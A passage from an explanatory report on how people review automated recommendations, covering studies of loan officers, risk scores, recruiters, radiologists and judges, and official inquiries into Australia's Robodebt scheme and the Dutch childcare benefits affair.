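| Referral by a client or acquaintance | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Application taken in a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
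| Officer behind colleagues on approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had read | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Busiest hours of the day | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Just before or after a public holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

The first five rows list signs that the officer used soft information. For example, one officer wrote that a borrower's debts had grown because of a house renovation that was now finished. This is some of the most direct evidence that asking for explanations like the electrician's can be worthwhile.

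The next three rows concern officers' incentives. Officers may be lenient with people from their home province. They are also supposed to visit the employees who take applications, to check that nobody misrepresents a borrower, but remote areas take a long time to reach. The company also encourages rivalry by showing each officer's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room. Officers who had fallen behind made less profitable changes.

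Chen and colleagues interpret the rows about other loans and repeated document requests as algorithm aversion. They reason that the AI is better at complicated debts and has already read the documents, so an officer who trusted it would rely on it for both. One officer told them that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". But an officer may have trusted the AI and struggled with a complicated case, as Jansen's underwriters did. Officers may also have asked for documents again because they were being careful. The effect of these requests was no longer statistically significant when the researchers considered all twelve circumstances together. The evidence for aversion is therefore weaker than the evidence that officers did worse with borrowers who had several debts.

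The last two rows are meant to capture mental fatigue. The effects were small over the whole year.

### How Chen and colleagues estimated the AI's profit

Nobody knows what the company would have earned by following the AI in 2024, so the researchers had to estimate it. In their worked example, the AI recommended a limit of ¥100,000 at 15.8 per cent, but the officer approved ¥200,000 at 13.8 per cent. The borrower then drew ¥100,000 and repaid it within the year, giving the company a profit of ¥5,933.

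The AI's limit was half the officer's, so Chen and colleagues assume that under the AI the borrower would have drawn half as much, ¥50,000. They halve each repayment of principal and recalculate the interest at the AI's higher rate. This gives a profit of ¥3,491. The officer's contribution is

(5,933 − 3,491) / 100,000 = 2.44 per cent.

For each yuan lent, however, the AI did better in this example, earning about 7.0 per cent on ¥50,000 while the officer earned 5.9 per cent on ¥100,000. The officer's total profit is higher only because the calculation assumes that the ¥50,000 the AI did not lend earns nothing. Officers' higher average profit must also come from lending more, because the method gives both sides the same default rate and officers charged less interest. Differences in loan size alone account for about 37 per cent of the variation in officers' contributions, while all twelve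 circumstances in the table, together with the month, the industry and the individual officer, account for about 3 per cent.

The assumption about default is the most serious weakness. Miao Liu of Boston College, in a May 2026 discussion of the paper by Chen and colleagues, calls it the "most troubling" one because it implies that the AI's recommendations contain no extra information about who will default. Suppose an officer doubles the AI's recommended loan from ¥100,000 to ¥200,000, the borrower can't keep up with the larger repayments, and the lender loses ¥20,000. The method assumes that the smaller loan would also have failed, losing ¥10,000, so it attributes only the other ¥10,000 to the officer's decision. But the borrower might have repaid the smaller loan and earned the lender ¥8,000, in which case the decision cost ¥28,000.

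The AI would have refused 61 per cent of the borrowers. Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have replaced each of them with another borrower at the previous month's average rate, and that the replacement would have repaid exactly as the actual borrower did. If the AI can recognise bad risks at all, the replacements should have repaid better than the borrowers it refused.

Not all the errors favour the officers. The AI's higher rates and shorter terms might have caused some defaults that the officers avoided. Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison of circumstances using only the 15,513 loans that had not defaulted and got similar results, but that check leaves out the loans for which the assumption matters most.

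The records also contain only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law bars the company from keeping information about rejected applicants. Chen and colleagues say that officers rarely refuse somebody the AI has approved. Liu replies that the missing cases could still distort the results on soft information. Officers mostly write about family support or good prospects when they have decided to approve, and there is no record of what happened to applicants whose stories failed to persuade them.

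The study gives fairly good evidence about when officers' changes tend to be better or worse, but only weak evidence that bringing the officers back raised profits overall.

It provides even less evidence about borrowers. About 16 per cent of the loans in the sample defaulted, which the company defines as a payment being more than 10 days late. The company still recovers nearly all the principal. Its methods can include visiting borrowers, contacting their relatives and business associates to shame them into paying, and suing, so a profitable loan may still have harmed the borrower.

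### What happened when the company rewarded loan quality

In the first half of 2024, the officers received a salary and a bonus, and the company did not explicitly consider the quality of their loans when it evaluated them. From 1 July, its evaluations gave equal weight to the number of approvals and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months.

The officers' use of soft information then became more valuable, most clearly when they wrote about family support. The loss associated with shared home provinces fell from 1.57 points to 0.31, and the loss in remote areas fell from 0.88 to 0.20. This suggests that some of the harm from human discretion came from how the company rewarded officers, as Indarte suspected with the car lender.

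Other problems grew. The loss when an officer was behind on approvals rose from 0.60 to 0.94 points, perhaps because approvals still made up half of the evaluation. Officers also did worse with borrowers who had other loans, and during the busiest hours, which had made no difference before. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who had more at stake relied less on the AI and found the decisions more tiring.

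The new evaluation may not have caused all of this. It applied to every officer at once, so there was no comparison group, and around the same time the company separated the loan department from the one that finds customers. Officers also had another six months to get used to the AI. The study also leaves out loans that borrowers were still repaying when the researchers collected the data. This probably removed a larger share of the recent loans than of the older ones, and the recent loans that remained may have been those that borrowers repaid quickly.

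### Investment advice and the effect of a banker's name

A person can also change how customers respond to an algorithm. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank that was considering letting its customers invest in other people's personal loans. They trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict default from seven facts, including the borrower's income, occupation and reason for borrowing. In a test, it predicted the outcome of 73 per cent of the loans correctly.

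In September 2021, 27 of the bank's advisers each assessed 10 loans from a set of 24. They judged each loan's risk and recommended whether to invest, then saw the AI's risk estimate and could change their answers. The researchers checked one of each adviser's first answers and one of their final answers, chosen at random, and paid €10 for a correct recommendation.

The advisers' final recommendations agreed with the AI's 70 per cent of the time. They were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving advisers the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. With only 27 advisers, however, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2. The advisers also saw only the seven facts that the AI had used and could not talk to the borrowers,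 so they could not add soft information as the Chinese loan officers did.

In the second stage, the researchers approached customers in two branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made a first decision about 10 loans, received advice, and then made a final decision. One group learned that the advice came from an AI, and a second learned that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group received the same advice as the second, but the researchers said it came from a banker alone.

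Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier loans, and they ended up with more money as a result. Describing the advice as purely human rather than mentioning both made no significant difference, so customers don't seem to have believed that a banker and an AI together would be more accurate. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement mainly increased emotional trust.

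The advice itself was no better with a banker, as both versions were right about seven of the 10 loans that customers saw. Customers thought the version with a banker came from a single banker, but the researchers used the most common recommendation among all the advisers who had assessed each loan, to avoid unusual advice. This removes much of the inconsistency that a customer would face when dealing with one adviser.

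Customers gained from trusting the banker because the advice was usually right, although three of the 10 recommendations in each version were wrong. A banker's involvement would probably make bad advice more persuasive too. Yang and colleagues accept that it can reduce customers' resistance to an algorithm "for better or worse". A bank could therefore add a person to a poor system and gain more trust from customers without correcting any of the system's mistakes.

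## Experiments on people who check automated recommendations

Many firms and public agencies respond to worries about automation by having a person review each recommendation before it takes effect. The reviewer can follow the system too readily (automation bias) or not readily enough (algorithm aversion). Experimenters can count both kinds of mistake because, unlike most lenders, they can use cases whose outcomes they already know.

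### Volunteers with a risk score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, describe two forms of automation bias. Reviewers make omission errors when they don't notice that the system has gone wrong, and commission errors when they follow the system without considering evidence against it. Green and Chen also note that people forgive an algorithm's mistake less readily than the same mistake by a person.

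Their own experiment used a score that predicted whether a defendant released before trial would miss a court date or be arrested again. It was about as accurate as the scores that US courts use. They recruited 554 people online and gave each of them 25 profiles of real defendants. For each defendant, participants estimated the risk on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and a randomly chosen group also saw the score. Courts had released all of these defendants, so Green and Chen knew the outcomes and could pay a bonus for accuracy:

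reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)².

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 50 per cent always earns 0.75, whereas a prediction of zero earns 1 if the defendant kept to the terms and nothing if the defendant broke them.

They measured the score's influence on predictions about each defendant as

influence = (t − c) / (r − c),

where r is the score, t is the average prediction by people who saw it, and c is the average by people who didn't. If the score is 50 per cent and the two groups average 40 and 30, the influence is 0.5, meaning that people moved halfway towards the score.

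Participants who saw the score made less accurate predictions than the score itself. The more confident participants tended to do worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. Although the score did not use race, participants used it differently depending on the defendant's race. The score's influence towards a higher prediction was 25.9 per cent stronger for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4 per cent more likely to predict a higher risk than the score did when the defendant was black.

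*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* describes a second experiment, in which Green and Chen added loan applications and tested several ways of presenting the score. Almost every version made people's predictions more accurate than they were without help. But no version led participants to rely on the score more when it was right and less when it was wrong, and racial bias remained in all of them.

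A score may also change what people think a decision is about. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, warn that showing officials a risk score could shift public policy without democratic debate, because it changes how they weigh risk against other aims. A loan officer who sees a default score at the top of every file might similarly think less about whether the loan would help the applicant.

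The participants in the 2019 experiments were members of the public doing a short online task, so these results are better evidence about untrained reviewers than about judges or loan officers.

### Why a better system can make reviewers less careful

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School offers a theory of how reviewers decide when to pay attention. In the model that Dell’Acqua sets out in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a recruiter must decide whether a job candidate is good or bad. A share p of candidates are good. The system gives each candidate a signal s between 0 and 1, and good candidates tend to get higher signals. A number a measures the system's precision. When a is 1 the signal is worthless, and it becomes more informative as a rises. After seeing the signal, the recruiter thinks the candidate is good with probability

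P = p sᵃ⁻¹ / [p sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − p)(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹].

A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. Examining the file always reveals the truth but subtracts C, leaving the recruiter with 1 − C. The recruiter therefore examines the file only when P lies between C and 1 − C, and otherwise follows the signal.

Suppose half the candidates are good and examining a file costs 0.1. The formula then gives these results for systems of different quality.

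| Accuracy of the system alone | Files the recruiter doesn't examine | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 96.9% | 90% | 0.7% |

When the system's accuracy rises from 75 to 87.5 per cent, many more signals are strong enough for the recruiter to skip the file. The system makes fewer mistakes, but the recruiter catches a smaller share of them, so more get through overall. At 96.9 per cent, the system makes so few mistakes that the lack of checking matters less.

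For the recruiter in this example, the effort saved by moving to the 87.5 per cent system outweighs the extra mistakes, so the recruiter isn't being careless. But a firm that cares only about correct decisions is worse off. Dell'Acqua suggests stronger incentives might help, although the experiment did not test them.

The model also implies that algorithm aversion improves decisions, because a recruiter who distrusts the system examines more files. This follows from the assumption that examining a file always reveals the truth. But a credit analyst can't find out in advance whether an applicant will default, so one who distrusts a good system may replace its predictions with worse ones.

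### What 181 recruiters did

Dell'Acqua tested the theory by hiring 181 professional recruiters online, at their usual hourly rates plus a bonus for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 résumés, the first 12 for practice, and decided which candidates to interview, judging them only on mathematical ability. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters got no recommendations. The others got recommendations that were perfect, 85 per cent accurate or 75 per cent accurate, and they knew how accurate their system was.

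The table shows the results for the other 32, after adjusting for differences between recruiters and leaving out 19 who failed an attention check.

| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Recommendations followed | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | n/a | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 53% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 74% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 85% | 18.8 |

Recruiters clearly spent less time on each résumé with the better of the two imperfect systems than with the weaker one, but there is little evidence that they also made worse decisions. The gap of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be chance. On a 10-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, they scored about 0.2 points higher with the weaker system, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

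Inattention is also a doubtful explanation for the mistakes. Recruiters with the 85 per cent system could have been right about 85 per cent of the time by accepting every recommendation. They were right only 74 per cent of the time because they rejected about a quarter of the recommendations, and the averages imply that only about three in ten of those rejections corrected a mistake. They seem to have spent little time on the files and still overruled the system. Even recruiters who knew that their system was almost always right rejected 15 per cent of its recommendations.

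More experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the weakest system and worse with the stronger ones, apparently because they were more willing to rely on their own judgement. Dell'Acqua concludes that firms may sometimes get better results from a less accurate system. The experiment suggests that reviewers adjust their effort to a system's quality, but it is a weak reason to choose a worse system on purpose.

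### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) report an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* in which seeing an AI's predictions did not make professional radiologists more accurate on average. The radiologists did become more accurate when they got contextual information about the case, which the AI didn't have.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight when they combined it with their own, which is a form of algorithm aversion, and wrongly treated it as independent of what they already knew.

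A hypothetical patient shows why it matters whether an AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's. Before anyone looks at the scan, the patient is as likely to have a disease as not. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in people with the disease, which raises the probability to 80 per cent. The AI also reports odds of four to one. If its evidence were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to one, or 94 per cent. But if the AI was responding to the same shadow, it has added nothing and the probability is still 80 per cent, so counting the shadow twice would make the estimate too high. Giving the AI too little weight has the opposite effect, but there is no reason for the two errors to cancel out in a particular case.

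An underwriter who reads an AI agent's memo alongside a credit score could make the same mistake, since the memo and the score may rely on the same payslips and bank statements.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, cases should usually go to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Lenders already divide applications similarly when they refer uncertain ones to an analyst, but under the paper's design the analyst would decide those cases without seeing the score.

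### When a person and a system do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

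This comparison is demanding because people can become more accurate with an AI's help and still be less accurate than the AI alone, as Green and Chen's volunteers were. But it is the right comparison for a firm deciding whether to add a reviewer to an automated process. If the system already makes better decisions than the reviewer would alone, the firm should expect the review to make decisions less accurate on average, unless the reviewer is unusually good at choosing when to step in. As systems improve, this may apply to more tasks.

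The firm may still want a reviewer, because an average doesn't distinguish many small mistakes from one disastrous decision, and an applicant may value being able to explain an unusual month to a person.

### Judges who overrule the score

Evidence from courts suggests that professionals often resist automated advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review studies of risk scores in criminal justice and find frequent overrides, at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and little sign that judges rely on the scores too much. Kentucky required judges to consider a pretrial risk score that recommended releasing 90 per cent of defendants without bail money. Green and Chen report that the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, before falling back towards its earlier level. Judges in Virginia also paid less attention to a sentencing score over time,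 the opposite of what one would expect if automation bias grew with familiarity.

The best test is a randomised field trial of 1,891 cases, in which judges had a score called the Public Safety Assessment for some pretrial release decisions and not for others. Judges followed the recommendation 70 per cent of the time when they saw it, but their error rates did not change significantly. A rough calculation suggests that a trial of this size could miss a difference of three or four percentage points.

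Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, say the trial involved a single judge, who saw the score in randomly chosen cases. What the judge learned from those cases could have affected decisions in the others, which would hide part of the score's effect. The trial's researchers tested for this carry-over and found none, but accepted that the test might have been too weak to detect it.

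The null result doesn't mean that the judge was wrong to resist the score, because following it may have brought little benefit. Another analysis of the score, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, found that its recommendations would have led to more mistakes than judges made alone, and to cash bail for too many people.

Frequent overrides aren't evidence of good reviewing either. Judges in Virginia were more lenient than the score recommended towards some groups, including young defendants, but harsher towards black defendants. In a study of only 62 judges, Angelova and colleagues found that some did better than an algorithm's recommendations. These judges seem to have responded to useful facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants who lived in another state, although living out of state does little to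 predict whether a defendant will misbehave.

Most of these court scores come from simple formulas, and a judge can calculate the Public Safety Assessment from nine facts. Judges might find it harder to resist or correct a black box with thousands of inputs.

### Experts doing their own jobs

Some experts seem able to recognise bad advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which staff screening calls to a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. However, the paper also cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

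Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found the same disagreement among studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. Some found automation bias among experts and others did not, even when the systems had a similar role. Ziadeh and Knoche blame vague task descriptions, experiments with no realistic context, and too little testing with the systems' intended users. They also report that experts depend less on explanations of single recommendations because they can read the underlying data themselves. Expertise may therefore protect against automation bias, but researchers haven't established how often it does.

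Equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, which is known as the Rashomon effect. Lee and colleagues tested whether these arbitrary differences carry through to experts' decisions. At a selective US university, they built two equally accurate models and randomly chose which one's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applicants. The models put 73 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Among those applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

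The officers therefore seem to have protected applicants from most of the arbitrariness. But only about 4 per cent of the applicants in this group got in, and the data don't rule out an increase of up to about one percentage point, roughly a quarter of that figure. The university used scores mainly to help officers decide which files to read early, so the result may not apply to a lender whose score sets the default decision. Because officers saw only one score and did not know that another model disagreed, the experiment doesn't show whether telling reviewers about a model's uncertainty would help them.

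### Warning reviewers about bias

Reviewers might also correct for a system's bias if they knew about it. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 members of the public to make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers invented the recommendations and the charts, and made half of the recommendations wrong.

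For each participant, Daish and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between decisions about black and white candidates, and between decisions about men and women. The average gaps were smallest with the chart, and they conclude that it made people fairer. But participants made more decisions in that condition, and a gap based on more decisions is less affected by chance. The last row of the table shows the average gap we would expect if participants treated both groups alike and were right 60 per cent of the time, which is about how accurate they were in all three conditions.

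| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Gap by ethnicity, percentage points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap by sex, percentage points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from luck alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Luck alone would produce nearly the same pattern. These figures suggest that the different numbers of decisions distorted the results, although Daish and colleagues had run a simulation beforehand and judged that they would not. The study is therefore poor evidence that the charts reduced bias. Participants also agreed with the AI almost as often with the chart (57 per cent of cases) as without it (59 per cent), and they found the system harder to use with the chart.

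### Who takes the blame

A firm may want a reviewer partly so that somebody is responsible for the decision. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI ruled out unsafe actions and left each person with six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

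People with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. In this task, the AI improved people's decisions only when it left them one option, and so no real choice. Faas and colleagues warn against giving overseers a choice that exists only on paper. A banker who must approve hundreds of agent-written memos a day, with no time to check them, may be in that position.

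The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator nearest to a failure similarly absorbs the blame, even when they had little control, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She developed the idea from histories of accidents such as the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. These cases show that operators can be blamed in this way, but not how often they are. Faas and colleagues asked only how responsible people felt, so their experiment doesn't show whom an employer or a court would have blamed.

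Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, has since criticised rules that require a person to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that such rules depend on people overseeing algorithms effectively, which experiments show they often can't do. An agency can then defend a faulty system by pointing to the reviewer, so the rule makes the system look more legitimate without making it safer. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the planned oversight works, before they use it.

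Research on volunteers supports Green's premise better than research on professionals does. The hotline staff and the better judges added something useful. But Green's proposed remedy doesn't depend on every reviewer failing. Results vary so much between settings that an organisation has good reason to test its own reviewers instead of assuming they will catch mistakes.

### What reviewers need

The best-supported requirement is that the person checking has information the system doesn't. Such information helped the radiologists, and it probably explains why some judges did better than an algorithm. Loan officers who used soft information also tended to make more profitable changes.

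Reviewers also need to recognise bad recommendations, and rapid feedback may help them learn how. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that volunteers predicted reoffending fairly well in a study that told them straight away whether they were right, and considerably worse in studies that didn't. These were separate studies, so other differences between them may have contributed. A lender could mix in old applications whose outcomes it already knows, and tell reviewers whether they judged them correctly.

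Reviewers probably need enough time and a reason to use it, but the evidence for this is indirect. Ziadeh and Knoche report that overloaded users either trust the system too readily or stop using it. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters spent ten seconds longer on each résumé when they expected more mistakes, but their decisions were not clearly more accurate. None of these experiments tested whether people review better when they are rewarded for catching errors or penalised for missing them.

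A reviewer must also have the power to change the decision, or the review can't correct anything. Faas and colleagues' experiment suggests that having a real choice makes people feel more responsible, but it doesn't suggest that feeling responsible makes them more accurate.

Finally, reviewers have to stay good at the job after months or years of using the system. Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of using a system for the first time from the change that comes with habit:

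total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

If a new system raises accuracy by 5 percentage points at first, but growing reliance on it later lowers accuracy by 4 points, the lasting gain is only 1 point. The researchers also define a skilling effect, which compares the performance of people who lose a system they have been using with that of people who never had it. A negative skilling effect would be evidence of the fading skills that Bainbridge feared.

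Few experiments can measure either change. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of people working with algorithms and found that about three-quarters took place in artificial settings and only 51 examined the effects of repeated use. In the median trial, each person made 28 decisions, which is about two days' work for a loan officer who spends half an hour on each application.

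## Inquiries into automated debts, benefits and accounts

The reviewers in those experiments knew that a recommendation might be wrong. Official inquiries have examined three public scandals in which officials treated a computer's output as good evidence and left ordinary people to disprove it.

### How Robodebt turned honest reports into debts

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and reduces the payment for any fortnight in which the recipient earns more than a small amount. The tax office's records show only what an employer paid somebody over a longer period, often a whole year. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services compared these records with what recipients had reported, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

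Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. The system divided such totals evenly across the period:

26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

Each of the worker's 13 honest reports now looks A$1,000 too low. Suppose, as a simplification, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 would get 500 − 0.5 × 900 = A$50, so the worker appears to have received A$450 too much each fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. The department also added a 10 per cent penalty to many debts, which would bring this one to A$6,435, even though the worker owes nothing.

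Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the robodebt scheme, worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and claimed a student benefit in the second. Income averaging is accurate only for people whose pay doesn't vary, and the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of 'income averaging' lacked basic common sense*, by the policy researcher Peter Whiteford, reports that about 53 per cent of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

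### What compliance officers used to do

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but a mismatch used to start an investigation. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle it, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officers sometimes averaged income too, often after the recipient had agreed that the average was about right.

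Robodebt kept the comparison but removed most of the investigation. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years. Officers had previously done 20,000 reviews a year, so the planned reviews would have taken them 43 years. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week.

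Recipients now had to prove what they had earned as much as five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months and some former employers had closed. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. Trials in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact, and anybody who didn't respond had their income averaged by default. People who logged in and confirmed that the annual figure was correct also had their income averaged, and nobody had warned them how the department would use the figure. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

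The averaging rule was simple enough for any adult to understand and work out on paper, but the debt notices did not explain it, so recipients faced a black-box decision.

### Five years of warnings

The first warning came in November 2014, before the scheme existed. Another ministry, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received advice that averaging did not comply with the legislation, as LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports. A memo to ministers in February 2015 therefore noted that the scheme would need a change in the law. By March, the proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

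By January 2017, the press was reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began to examine the scheme. Officials explained away the 2014 advice with a false account of later changes to the design. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman accepted that the system raised accurate debts from the information available. Ministers later cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

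A tribunal cancelled some recipients' debts on appeal because an average cannot prove what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them. In August 2018 a law firm concluded in draft advice that the law did not permit averaging, but the department that had asked for it never had it finalised. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser had reached much the same conclusion. This was five years after the first legal advice.

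The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading others, one of them colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other the Ombudsman. The NACC cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who approved the scheme's development as a minister and later became prime minister. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, partly because their key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal court.

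The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Instead, it refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled other debts. A class action added A$112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average payment would be about A$3,800. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* says the first payments were expected before the end of 2026. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts total redress at about A$2.4 billion, most of it in cancelled and refunded debts.

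Money cannot repair all of the harm. The Commission identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices. The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reports that the Commissioner was confident there were others.

### Dutch caseworkers who did not know why a file was flagged

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, software helped choose whom to investigate, and people decided what happened next. The tax authority paid parents most of their childcare costs in advance and expected them to pay the rest. From 2013 it used a risk classification model trained on past applications known to be correct or incorrect. The model scored each application, and caseworkers reviewed those with the highest scores.

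Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that caseworkers received no information about why an application had scored highly. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority had established that the model used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and judged this discriminatory.

If caseworkers had known that the model was reacting to a sudden rise in childcare hours, they could have checked the hours. They knew only that the file was rated risky, so they had little choice but to look for anything wrong, and large files usually contain some fault. If a parent must produce 40 documents and each has a 2 per cent chance of being missing or unclear, there is about a 55 per cent chance of at least one gap. A caseworker who found a gap might also have taken it as confirmation that the model was right.

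As the tax authority applied the law, a parent who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs lost the benefit for the entire year. For example, a parent might have childcare costs of €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000, and receipts for only €1,700 of the remaining €2,000. Reducing the benefit in proportion to the missing €300 would mean reclaiming €250, but the authority would reclaim all €10,000. Joop's *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel*, an opinion article, also describes the authority reclaiming full amounts because of small errors.

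The model and the recovery rule caused different kinds of harm. Suppose two parents each have a €300 gap, but the model gives one a 2 per cent chance of a review and the other, who is not Dutch, a 6 per cent chance. If a review always finds the gap, their expected losses are as follows.

| Recovery rule | 2% chance of review | 6% chance of review |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | €5 | €15 |
| All-or-nothing | €200 | €600 |

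In this example, the model makes one parent's expected loss three times the other's, and the recovery rule makes both losses 40 times larger. A fair model would have spread the losses more evenly, but they would have been just as ruinous for the parents it selected.

Debts also made one another worse. A court in The Hague considered the case of a mother from whom the authority had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that officials deducted these debts from her rent and healthcare allowances and seized part of her wages, leaving her with €1,359 a month. She said she lost her home twice, which the State did not dispute.

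### How many Dutch parents were victims

Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, advised in a March 2017 memo that the office had acted unlawfully in one large fraud investigation and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not act on it. The National Ombudsman criticised the same investigation that August, but the all-or-nothing rule stayed in force until October 2019, when the country's highest administrative court stopped endorsing it. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the affair had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month.

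The number of victims is hard to establish. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), a government statement, reports that 69,000 people applied for redress and the authorities recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. But the newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of those recognised should not have qualified. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), NRC relied on internal documents and seven people close to the assessments, and senior officials had ignored repeated warnings. If NRC is right, the number of recognised parents who were actually victims could be 23,000 or fewer, and genuine victims waited longer because of the mistake.

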